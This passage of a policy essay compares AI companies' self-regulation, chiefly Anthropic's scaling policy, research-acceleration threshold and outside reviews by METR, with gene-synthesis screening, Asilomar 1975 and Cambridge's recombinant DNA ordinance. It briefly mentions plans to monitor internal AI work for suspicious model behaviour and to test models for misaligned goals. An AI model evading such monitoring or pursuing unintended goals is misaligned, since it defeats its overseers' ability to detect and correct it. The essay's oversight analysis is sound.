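A current threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how much harder the steps become when the danger is difficult to measure. As *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains, Anthropic can meet the threshold either by building a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by having its models make two years of progress, measured at the baseline rate, in one year. For the second, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so hiring more people or buying more computers would not count, and further acceleration must seem likely.

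If models would gain 10 points a year on some index of ability without much help from AI, the threshold would be 20 points a year. Reaching it is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic employees who used the strongest internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, yet the company's benchmark scores had risen only about 1.9 times as fast as before.

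The second step is difficult partly because the estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value could be above or below the threshold. METR also compared recent scores with those from before October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy compares progress with what would have happened without significant help from AI. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic wrote that its newest released model had not met the threshold, and called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company as a whole had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one, which is sensible when benchmark results arrive after the research they measure.

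At this threshold Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models pursue the goals their developers intended. But since February 2026 the policy has separated these plans from a stricter list of measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. The company describes the goals in its published roadmap as targets it will grade publicly rather than hard commitments.

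The fourth step has changed accordingly. The company's leaders now decide what to do when a threshold is reached, whereas a rule used to largely settle the matter. As recently as October 2024, Anthropic repeated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust review large advances in capability. When Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold, it said it was still evaluating the implications.

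### How one company's rules can spread

A company that spends money on safeguards may lose customers to rivals that don't. Anthropic's answer is what it calls a "race to the top". It hoped that publishing a strong policy would encourage competitors to adopt similar ones, and that these would become industry standards or the basis for laws.

Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies built classifiers against biological misuse like Anthropic's. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts 11 other companies with such frameworks. The order of events fits Anthropic's account but does not prove it, because governments were also pressing companies to adopt these frameworks. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish them.

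Competitors copied the form of Anthropic's policy more readily than they came to agree about the danger. The company had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other firms and governments to act. It now says this mostly failed, because it could rarely be sure that a model had crossed one.

The companies work on these problems together through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It compares safety practices, supports research on testing, and helps members exchange information. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share news of vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That year it also published technical reports on the main parts of a framework, covering setting thresholds, assessing capabilities, choosing safeguards and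 using outside assessors.

The Forum is useful because a single company sees only the attacks on its own models. It can also turn one firm's habits into a shared method that newcomers can follow. But its members fund it and it cannot stop a release, which makes it more like the Gordon Conference than NIH.

### Gene synthesis, where companies wrote the rules first

Companies that make DNA from genetic sequences their customers send faced a similar problem before the AI companies did. Most orders are harmless, but someone could order part of a dangerous virus. In 2009, five of these companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol.

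Members compare every gene a customer orders with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. They also check who the customer is and whether the order makes sense for that person or institution. An expert reviews anything suspicious, and the firm can refuse the order and alert the authorities. Members keep records so that investigators can trace an order later. The consortium estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

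The US government followed the companies. The Department of Health and Human Services issued similar voluntary guidance in 2010 and broadened it in 2023 to include makers of machines that let laboratories produce their own DNA. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules.

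This is good evidence that companies can lead. They could see the orders, they acted before the government did, and officials then built on their work. But if the estimate of 80% is right, a customer whom every member refuses can still look for a supplier in the other 20% of the market, and that supplier avoids the cost of screening. The 2024 rules, like NIH's in 1976, relied on conditions attached to federal funding, so they did not cover a buyer who spent private money.

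The comparison is also a little too favorable to the AI companies. A DNA supplier that screens its orders turns away a few customers and keeps nearly all of its business, while an AI company that obeys its own threshold may have to hold back its best product. The suppliers' success with screening is therefore weak evidence that AI companies will follow rules that could cost them much more.

### The company as author and judge of its own rule

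Critics of company leadership object that a firm which writes a rule, applies it and grades the result can choose whatever rule burdens it least. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that everything depends on trust, because the company can change the policy's contents at any time. By then, Anthropic had dropped its promise to halt dangerous work even if its competitors did not, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports.

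The company's own records show how this might happen without bad faith. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The change may well have produced better tests, and a regulator might have made the same decision, but Anthropic was excusing its own lateness.

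In May 2026 Anthropic also changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old threshold concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. To meet the new one, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the process of developing a weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new test looks harder to meet, which would mean the safeguards apply later.

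Some critics suspect the opposite motive. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's call for mandatory testing would bring accusations that he wanted strict rules to lock in his company's dominance. The two suspicions may be compatible, since a firm would gain most from a rule that it can meet cheaply but its rivals cannot.

One reply is to bring in outside testers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that such testers can disagree with the company in public. METR accepted Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed its research threshold by then. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests the review may have had some influence,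 although McCandlish had already promised a report on the subject.

Anthropic still sets the terms of outside reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but did neither. Anthropic could also remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers, which shifts some of that control away from management but keeps it within the company.

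Publication is another reply, and here too Anthropic has done more than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes to both the research and the weapons thresholds in its introduction. However, readers can judge only what they can see. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public version with the private one that METR read. Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that the figure might plausibly exceed two overall.

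McCandlish defended the later cuts to METR's study by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because helping developers go faster could worsen the danger the rule exists to limit. But it also means that the published information is least complete where a threshold matters most.

Securities law has filled part of the gap. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, and Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met the research threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic also disclosed more in successive drafts. In October it warned that it might not notice a major acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

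Laws that copy company practice go further than either testing or publication, because they also apply to firms that would rather not take part. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act all draw on the voluntary frameworks and require developers of the most capable models to write and publish policies for managing catastrophic risk. These developers can no longer go without a policy, but they can still choose modest terms because they draft it themselves. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints Mowshowitz discusses, says that Anthropic created a separate, weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy, with nothing binding on how it uses models internally.

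Anthropic does not claim that its own rules are enough. In his November essay, Amodei called for compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. He also wanted the law to block the training or release of models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Companies would still supply much of the knowledge, but they would no longer make the final decision on whether they had passed. Mowshowitz reports that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would also have overridden much state law, and that he was unsure it was better than no bill.

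## The case that neither group should decide alone

Anthropic decides which dangerous capabilities its safety policy covers, much as the organisers of Asilomar decided which hazards biologists would discuss in 1975. In each case, specialists defined the problem before outsiders could comment. In a 2015 essay on gene editing for Issues in Science and Technology, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that defining the problem this way takes the decision away from the public. Their objection applies to any experts who write their own rules, whether they work for a university or a company.

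### How a narrow question shuts people out

In March 2015 Berg, Baltimore and other biologists called for a worldwide moratorium on changing the human genome in ways that children would inherit. The US National Academies then announced a summit of experts, citing the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha welcomed the restraint but objected to Berg's statement, in his 2008 essay, that Asilomar allowed geneticists to "push research to its limits without endangering public health." They thought this assumed that scientists have a right to go as far as they can, and that only a danger to health can justify stopping them.

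Jasanoff and her colleagues argue that scientists begin with the risks they know best, which at Asilomar meant bacteria escaping from a laboratory. Everyone else then has to defer to them, because nobody else knows those risks as well. People who ask who will profit, or whether anyone should do the work at all, seem to have missed the point, so scientists reassure them about safety. But Jasanoff's group notes that studies of technical controversies have repeatedly traced public opposition to something other than ignorance, and that people can understand a technology and still disagree with experts about how to live with it.

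Some of what Berg wrote later fits this description. In 1995, Berg and Singer blamed public fear partly on the popularity of *The Andromeda Strain*, a thriller about a lethal microbe, and on "serious and demagogic commentators". But they also said scientists had not known whether the new cells and viruses posed any risk, so they did not treat the dispute simply as one between experts and an ignorant public.

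Genetically modified crops are the critics' main example. The scientists at Asilomar did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms, because they felt unable to assess the risks. US regulators later approved farm releases with little further deliberation, and activists had to sue to get the environmental reviews the law already required. Protesters destroyed research plots, consumers boycotted the food, and some countries restricted American imports. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha see this long dispute as citizens around the world reopening the questions Asilomar had excluded.

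The order of events fits their theory, but officials and companies made many choices between 1975 and the first crops, and a rule about laboratory containment did not oblige them to skip a public debate. Medicines are also a problem for the theory, because they came from the same technique and conference yet, as the three authors concede, won wider political acceptance. One likely reason is that patients could see what they gained. The authors add that some Americans still could not afford insulin 35 years after Genentech first made it with recombinant DNA, and that researchers tend to treat such unfairness as someone else's responsibility.

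In *Taking responsibility*, written for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) argued that the meeting's real legacy was its approach to self-regulation, more than any specific rule. Under this approach, scientists take responsibility for governing themselves and expect the public to trust them in return. Hurlbut thinks this may win acquiescence for a while but has eventually produced "reactive distrust".

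The 2015 essay offers some evidence for this. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." NIH then added a few public-interest representatives to its advisory committee. When the Human Genome Project began, Watson set aside money for ethics research, partly so that nobody could call him a closet eugenicist. The National Academies later proposed new oversight committees for embryonic stem cell research. Asilomar evidently did not settle the matter of trust permanently, but these episodes are weaker evidence that it caused the later distrust. Each new technique raised its own objections, and many people would have opposed destroying embryos whatever biologists had done in 1975.

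### The right to decide and the ability to decide well

On the third morning of the 1975 conference, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of activist scientists. The signatories were themselves bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, including Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had first isolated a gene. In passages Fredrickson quotes, they wrote that decisions about the research "must not be made without public participation" and that they did not believe molecular biologists could wisely regulate it on their own. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

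The demand for participation is about legitimacy, meaning who has the right to decide. Jasanoff and her colleagues similarly write that the human genome belongs equally to every member of the species. Daniel Singer, who organised the panel of lawyers at Asilomar, gave the scientists a simpler reason to include the public, which was that the public paid for their research. A third reason is that people outside the laboratory might catch an escaped disease. These arguments apply even if scientists judge well, because a committee of biologists could choose the right level of containment and still have no right to impose the remaining risk on the neighbours.

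Elected governments routinely delegate technical decisions to experts, which is a fair defence of the NIH guidelines because NIH is a public agency that answers to elected officials. The defence is weaker for the conference, whose participants Berg had picked, and weaker still for a company, whose directors voters cannot remove.

The letter's second objection is about who decides well, and evidence can count for or against it. If outsiders notice dangers that specialists miss, or balance risks more sensibly, specialists should want them involved even if they think outsiders have no right to take part. If outsiders only add confusion and delay, that is a reason against involving them, though the public may still have a right to decide.

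### What the 1975 conference left out

The Asilomar organisers excluded biological weapons. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, people at the time thought an international treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, had largely dealt with them. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. More varied participants would probably not have filled this serious gap, because they would not have known about the programme either.

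The organisers also left out the deliberate alteration of human genes. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), wrote that the conference concentrated on the safety of the new tools, "on the means, not the ends". In this case the organisers could not claim to be unaware of the issue. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a study of the German and American debates, describes a widely read 1972 book, funded by church organisations, in which scientists, philosophers, lawyers and theologians discussed gene therapy and the beginnings of life. Leon Kass, one of its contributors, had already called in *Science* for political control of such research. Berg had met Kass at a dinner at Maxine Singer's home in 1970, and they later corresponded about their discussion.

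The people most likely to raise these subjects were missing. Public interest groups took no part, according to the writer Eva Amsen, cited in InsideHook, and Fredrickson reported that no organisation of any kind had a representative. Nobody came from the developing world, and Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the lack of ecologists with a global point of view.

Jasanoff and her colleagues overstate their case when they write that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale did not enter the discussion. The conference's final statement described large-scale work as riskier and called for scientists to defer any culture above ten litres that made harmful products. It did leave out what industry would mean for farmers, patients and the ownership of discoveries.

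Berg and Baltimore answer, according to Grace, that the conference succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. This is convincing as an explanation. Participants could barely agree about containment alone, and on the last morning one shouted that the organisers had "prostituted" his working group's report. A debate about human embryos would probably have left them with no rules at all. Even Cobb, who criticises how biotechnology developed, notes that the 1975 meeting had one limited aim, which a vote could achieve.

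This defence, however, addresses only the charge about quality. Even on a narrow question, agreement among researchers does not give them anyone else's permission. The narrow question also suited the researchers. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg, who wrote in 2008 that they feared public debate would bring "crippling restrictions". A narrow meeting does little harm if another body takes up the remaining questions in time. With crops, that didn't happen until the products were already on their way to market.

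### A citizens' review in Cambridge

The best evidence on how well lay people judge such risks comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory there for recombinant DNA research at P3, the second-highest level of physical containment. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix*, a local weekly, ran the cover headline "Biohazards at Harvard", and The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* credits the story with helping to start the dispute. The city council held its first hearing before an overflow crowd on 23 June, the day NIH released its guidelines.

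After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reported. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the hazards. Mayor Alfred Vellucci set a standard that no laboratory could meet, telling reporters that he would not vote for the research without "a 100 per cent guarantee" of safety.

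The city appointed nine residents in August. The Harvard Crimson's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents to Sit* lists the city's health commissioner, a nun who was secretary to a hospital board, a structural engineer, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor. Other members included a specialist in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, and Sheldon Krimsky, who studied urban and environmental policy at Tufts University and later wrote one of the main histories of the controversy. None of the nine did scientific research, but several knew more about disease than the average resident, so the group was not a random sample of the public.

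The council asked the board only to decide whether the proposed P3 research might harm public health in the city. Cambridge Day reports that its members worked like a jury and heard arguments from both sides. The scientists who favoured the research presented a more polished case, and the existing data supported their case. In December the board reached a united recommendation, despite the bitter hearings that had led to its creation.

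The board recommended that P3 experiments go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. The most important was that every P3 experiment use bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 standard. Hayes explained that researchers might later move some P4 experiments into P3 laboratories, and that the weaker bacteria would add protection "at not much trouble to the researcher". The idea came from a University of Michigan study that recommended such bacteria at every level of containment, although Michigan's regents had limited the requirement to P3 and P4 to save money.

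People on both sides praised the result. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said the board had educated itself well and used sober judgement, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, a report for Harvard's student newspaper. Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, also liked the board's report. His one reservation was that the precautions were strong enough for P4 work. He doubted that any of the 12 other NIH-funded research sites required EK2 bacteria in their P3 laboratories.

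Early in 1977 the council turned the recommendations into law. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined the other eight members in a unanimous vote. The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* calls the law the nation's first on recombinant DNA research. The law also required that laboratory technicians sit on the committees that oversaw the work, and that staff receive safety training. Technicians would be among the first to fall ill after an accident, yet the NIH guidelines had not guaranteed them a place on these committees.

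Unlike the NIH guidelines, the ordinance also bound companies that took no federal money. The current text, *Recombinant DNA Ordinance Cambridge MA* (Cambridge Public Health Department, 2022), covers corporations, firms and partnerships as well as universities. If NIH abolishes its guidelines, the last version will stay in force in Cambridge. In 1981 the council made companies share the cost of enforcement. Councillor Sandra Graham said the city could not leave private industry to regulate itself, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

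This record is strong evidence against the view that lay people will panic or fail to understand. The board heard a frightening story and a demand for certainty, and accepted neither. After about five months, it reached a conclusion close to that of the NIH experts. The delay held up work at MIT but not at Harvard, whose P3 laboratory would not be ready until May or June 1977.

The evidence is weaker on whether citizens can write rules from scratch, because experts had already drafted the guidelines and the board's job was to check and strengthen them. Its extra caution about weakened bacteria turned out to be unnecessary, but so did much of the caution at Asilomar. The council asked the nine residents only about public health, not whether people should alter human genes, and Berg and Baltimore thought the same kind of limit had made agreement possible in 1975. Cambridge therefore shows that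 the public can help answer a narrow technical question, an approach the organisers of Asilomar had not tried.

The rules did not drive companies away either. In *Consensus from Controversy*, Feldman and Lowe (2008) describe the ordinance as the most restrictive in the country but argue that it created an unexpectedly friendly setting for business, which anchored the biotechnology industry in Cambridge. Nearby towns then passed their own versions of the rules, according to the historian Robin Scheffler, whose research is described in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*. Companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the ordinance may deserve only part of the credit, but they were evidently willing to operate under rules that citizens had helped to make.

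### The anniversary summit of 2025

The organisers of the 2025 summit tried to answer the criticism that the 1975 Asilomar conference had been a meeting of insiders. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, and Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, brought together about 300 participants for four days that February, with support from the Science History Institute. The participants came from 25 countries, according to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026). They included regulators, company founders, social scientists, artists, members of Indigenous groups, and campaigners for and against genetically modified crops. About a fifth were younger researchers, whom the organisers called "next-generation leaders".

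*A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that Campos, in his welcome, told participants that some people remember the 1975 conference as a model of responsible self-government, some as a needless disruption of research, and others as an elitist attempt to escape regulation. He wanted the new meeting to have room for all these views, but it was still by invitation. Naomi Kosmehl of the campaign group Save Our Seeds attended on a grant as one of the younger participants, and the introduction to her account (Kosmehl, 2025) calls the meeting an "exclusive event".

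The organisers divided the discussion into five themes:

- research on pathogens, and biological weapons;
- AI and biotechnology;
- synthetic cells and mirror life;
- the release of engineered organisms beyond the laboratory;
- the future of biotechnology, including the public's part in shaping it.

The 1975 organisers had left out two of these, biological weapons and deliberate release. But participants again did not discuss human genetic engineering. They also did not discuss experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even though this meeting's organisers had specifically suggested the topic. Nobody debated gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population, although critics of the technology were present. Cobb, who took part, says the organisers did not want these gaps. A varied guest list and an open agenda evidently don't ensure discussion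 of the hardest questions.

One researcher also said he would happily drink a mixture containing his synthetic microbe, echoing a scientist who in 1975 had described swallowing his own engineered bacteria. The remark was meant to reassure people who may have wanted to discuss something else, which is close to what Hurlbut and his colleagues complain about.

The 27 entreaties came out after three more months of drafting and endorsement. Some were quite specific, such as the one on AI, which suggests graded levels of access to biological data, modelled on the containment levels that grew out of the first Asilomar. The discussions behind it considered Evo 2, an AI model of genomes. Its developers left out the sequences of viruses that infect humans, but within a month of publication a user had put them back and posted the result online. Other entreaties settled less, including two on genetic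 engineering in wildlife conservation that only set out the arguments on each side and expressed hope that people might work together.

Some participants were frustrated that they had not got further. Jonathan Silberg, a bioscientist at Rice, told Cernea Clark that he saw the meeting as "the first leg of a relay race". Making Science Public uses the philosophy of language to make a sharper criticism. The scientists of 1975 promised to work only with proper containment, and NIH could turn that promise into a rule. An entreaty is a request to somebody else, so the people who sign it commit themselves to nothing that a regulator could adopt. Scientists still address the public afterwards and rarely involve it in writing the text.

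The point about commitment is right, but requests can work. In 1974 Berg's group asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, and NIH did so because the request was specific and NIH had the power to grant it. Most of the people at the 2025 summit had no dangerous experiment to give up, so a promise from them would have meant little. A more serious weakness is that no agency had agreed in advance to answer the summit's entreaties. The Cambridge board also produced only recommendations, but the council had asked for them and was waiting to vote.

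### What common cause with the public would have to mean

Berg's critics could accept his advice to work with the public, but not the 1975 conference as an example of it. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha want people outside the field to help choose the questions before experts begin to answer them. They think even citizen juries and public consultations fall short, because the organisers usually fix the agenda and hold a single round. Cambridge also falls short by that standard, although its biosafety committee still exists. The three critics prefer a method that the US National Research Council proposed in 1996, in which people analyse a risk, discuss what matters about it, and later return to both the analysis and the original question. NIH similarly revised its containment levels as evidence came in, but it did not reconsider what the rules were for.

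The public would also need the power to refuse. In 2011 the German Ethics Council considered whether to let doctors test embryos for genetic disease before implanting them. Eleven members wanted to ban the testing entirely, while thirteen wanted to allow it under strict conditions. The council published both opinions, and the German parliament followed the majority. The country got a rule despite the advisers' disagreement because an elected body could choose between their positions. Berg himself thought only politics could settle such questions.

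All this takes time, and Berg wanted norms as early as possible. A moratorium can serve both aims by pausing the riskiest work while others deliberate. Biologists used one in 1974 to prepare for a meeting of scientists, and Cambridge used one in 1976 to give nine residents time to learn the subject. Organisers could have combined the two approaches by having the biologists warn of the risks and stop work, then having a mixed group of scientists and citizens advise NIH on when and how to resume.

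The harder problem is where the authority would come from. The Cambridge council could bind every laboratory within the city limits, and the German parliament every clinic in Germany. Jasanoff and her colleagues want decisions about the human genome to be accountable to humanity as a whole, but humanity has no elected body. A laboratory may also be able to avoid one country's rules by moving to another.

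## Whether commercial interest ended the chance to regulate recombinant DNA

Berg's claim that regulation comes too late once companies dominate a field seems to come partly from the late 1970s, when Congress debated laws on recombinant DNA but passed none. According to Grace, Berg believed that people lost interest in banning the research once they expected it to become a business. Cobb goes further, writing that once large financial interests are involved, it is too late to do much, at least until the harm becomes overwhelming. Genetic engineering is a good test of both claims because the first patent application, the first safety rules, Genentech and the bills in Congress all appeared within about four years.

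### The patent application that came before the conference

In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that Boyer, Cohen and John Morrow, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, had copied frog genes in bacteria. The article described "bacterial factories" that might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who worked in Stanford's technology licensing office, read it and saw a commercial opportunity. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Cohen hesitated, but Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave the profits of basic research to private industry. Cohen disclosed the invention to Stanford on 24 June. A month later he and Boyer signed the letter calling for a moratorium. In November, while the moratorium was in force, Stanford applied in their names for a patent on the basic method.

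Stanford's lawyer then asked Cohen and Boyer's co-authors on the key papers to give up any claim to be inventors. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused. In January 1975 Morrow asked how anyone could patent methods that NIH had mainly paid for. Two weeks before the conference, Reimers reported that Stanford's biochemists worried about how it would look to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". They discussed dropping the application or handing it to an outside body, but Stanford went ahead. Helling later recalled that he raised the subject with Cohen at the conference and that Cohen refused to discuss it.

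The dates below come mainly from Yi and from Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine profile of Berg.

| Date | Commercial events | Rules and bills |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 1974 | Cohen discloses the invention to Stanford | Cohen and Boyer sign the moratorium letter |
| November 1974 | Stanford applies for the patent | The moratorium is in force |
| February–March 1975 | The US Patent Office accepts most claims on the method in a first decision | The Asilomar conference agrees its rules |
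| April–June 1976 | Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson found Genentech | NIH issues its guidelines |
| 1977 | Genentech announces that bacteria have made a human hormone, somatostatin | Members of Congress propose strict controls |
| 1978 | Genentech makes human insulin in bacteria | The bills stall, and NIH begins to loosen its guidelines |
| 1980 | Genentech sells shares to the public | NIH moves nearly all experiments to its lowest level of concern |

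Commercial interest did not by itself prevent regulation. Stanford had a patent application pending when the biologists voted at Asilomar, and Genentech was about two months old when NIH issued its guidelines. It helped that few people at the conference knew about the application.

Berg's deadline, however, was the point when companies came to dominate the research, and that came later. In January 1980 NIH was still funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects, and Genentech did not go public until nine months later. If Congress gave up on legislation in 1978, it did so while publicly funded scientists were still doing much of the research.

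### Why Congress passed no law

The NIH guidelines did not cover companies that took no federal money, and critics pointed this out before NIH issued them. According to Yi, Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994), a history of American and British policy on genetic engineering, sorts the objectors at an NIH hearing on the draft into three groups. Some thought scientists knew too little about the risks, some wanted more public representation, and some objected that the rules would not cover privately funded work. NIH published largely what its scientific advisers had recommended.

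Congress could have closed the gap. Early in 1977 Representative Richard Ottinger proposed a resolution that called recombinant DNA potentially devastating to public health. It demanded strict adherence to the NIH guidelines, with prison or fines of up to $50,000 for violations. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an 11-member national commission, made up mostly of nonscientists, to license and regulate laboratories. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills on the subject.

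Berg opposed this kind of legislation. He told Congress that laws on the content and methods of research would stifle creativity and drive young scientists away. When a California legislator implied that Berg supported a state bill that would permanently require rules at least as strict as NIH's, Berg replied that he was "unalterably opposed" to its intent. This makes his later warning harder to interpret. If the promise of products did kill the bills, it produced the result he was working for. He may have wanted rules that NIH could revise and objected only to fixing them in law. That would be consistent with his praise for Asilomar, but the failure of the bills would then be a poor example of regulation coming too late.

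Historians and participants have offered three explanations for the failure: the promise of products, new evidence that the hazard was small, and lobbying by scientists.

Berg's explanation, the promise of products, fits the dates only loosely. In December 1977 Genentech's scientists announced that bacteria had made somatostatin, the first sign that the method could produce useful human proteins. Two months later Berg sensed that the political storm was easing. But Lederberg had publicly described the promise in May 1974, when he said that copying animal genes might completely change how drug companies made insulin and antibiotics, and Congress still took up its bills almost three years later. Somatostatin may have helped to turn opinion, but bacteria did not make human insulin until September 1978, seven months after Berg noticed the easing and too late to have started it.

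The evidence about hazards had changed more. In February 1978 Berg drafted a public letter revising the 1974 letter. He wrote that scientists had completed more than 250 recombinant DNA studies and seen no sign of harm to people or the environment. He never published the draft because, according to Distillations, the drive for legislation was already fading.

That record was good evidence against common accidents but little evidence against rare ones. If one study in a hundred had caused a noticeable accident, the chance of seeing none in 250 studies would have been only about 8%, but at a rate of one in a thousand it would have been about 78%. The scientists had also worked under containment, so no one could tell from their record what would happen without it.

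Biologists found a better reason for confidence when they discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain introns, stretches of DNA that a cell must edit out of its working copy before it can make the protein. Bacteria seemed to lack the machinery for this, so a natural animal gene inserted into *E. coli* would be unlikely to produce a working protein. This weakened one of the main fears of 1975, that a researcher copying random animal DNA might accidentally give bacteria a dangerous new ability.

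Scientists also lobbied hard. Berg travelled the country speaking to city councils and university boards to head off what he called "pre-emptive strikes". *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate, describes Watson's cultural and political campaign, from 1975 onwards, against any legislation on the research. Distillations reports that Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill under pressure from the scientific community. Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, thought the central theme of the controversy was scientists' belief in their right to govern themselves, which they had already used to justify a moratorium and now used to oppose Congress.

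The evidence and the lobbying probably both helped defeat the bills. Ottinger had justified strict controls by pointing to a danger to health, and every year without an accident made that argument harder to sustain. Scientists were well placed to make this case because legislators depended on them to interpret the evidence. The prospect of commercial products gave politicians another reason to abandon the bills, but the bills could have failed without it.

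Scientists' lobbying was also hard to separate from commerce. Cohen worked against legislative control of the research while he was an inventor on Stanford's patent application and an adviser to Cetus, a biotechnology company in Berkeley. He said he would gain nothing personally from the patent and was reluctant to go further into business for fear of damaging his credibility. Legislators who heard from scientists like him could not easily tell how much the new industry's prospects, rather than evidence, had shaped their judgement.

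A supporter of Berg could reply that Congress was lucky. If the hazard had been real but slow to appear, the same lobbying and hopes for new drugs might have stopped a law that the country needed. This worry is reasonable, but the episode cannot confirm it, because legislators lost interest in a danger that was turning out to be small. They might have behaved differently if laboratory workers had started falling ill.

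### The loosening of the guidelines

NIH began relaxing its rules in late 1978, particularly for experiments with *E. coli* and with DNA from higher organisms. By January 1980 it had moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Over the same period it gave local institutions more of the administration, cut duplicate reviews and exempted some experiments, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*.

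Yi, citing Wright, attributes the weaker guidelines partly to commercial interest. He argues that campaigns for deregulation and for private ownership of research gained political momentum together from the mid-1970s, and that they contributed to both the weaker guidelines and the Bayh-Dole Act. NIH did begin loosening its guidelines within months of Genentech's success with insulin.

The NIH guidelines bound universities but not companies, so academic biologists had the most to gain directly from looser rules. They had wanted looser rules since 1975 for reasons unrelated to profit, such as finishing an experiment before a rival did. The discovery of introns also gave NIH a scientific reason to relax the rules it relaxed first. Commercial pressure may have sped up the change, but the change can be explained without it.

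### The race to clone insulin

Soon after the conference, several groups began competing to put the gene for insulin into bacteria. They included Howard Goodman's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, and Genentech, which started in Boyer's laboratory, also at UCSF. Each met the NIH guidelines in a different way.

Goodman's group broke the NIH guidelines, which allowed researchers to use a new vector only after NIH had certified it. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher, got a plasmid called pBR322 from Boyer's laboratory and used it to copy rat insulin DNA between 16 January and 3 March 1977. He believed it was ready to use, but NIH had only approved it, not yet certified it. The group discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria long enough to show that one colony contained insulin sequences, and destroyed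 the bacteria only later. The university investigated after rumours spread and a reporter telephoned Boyer. The formal report to NIH is dated January 1978, almost a year after the group discovered its mistake.

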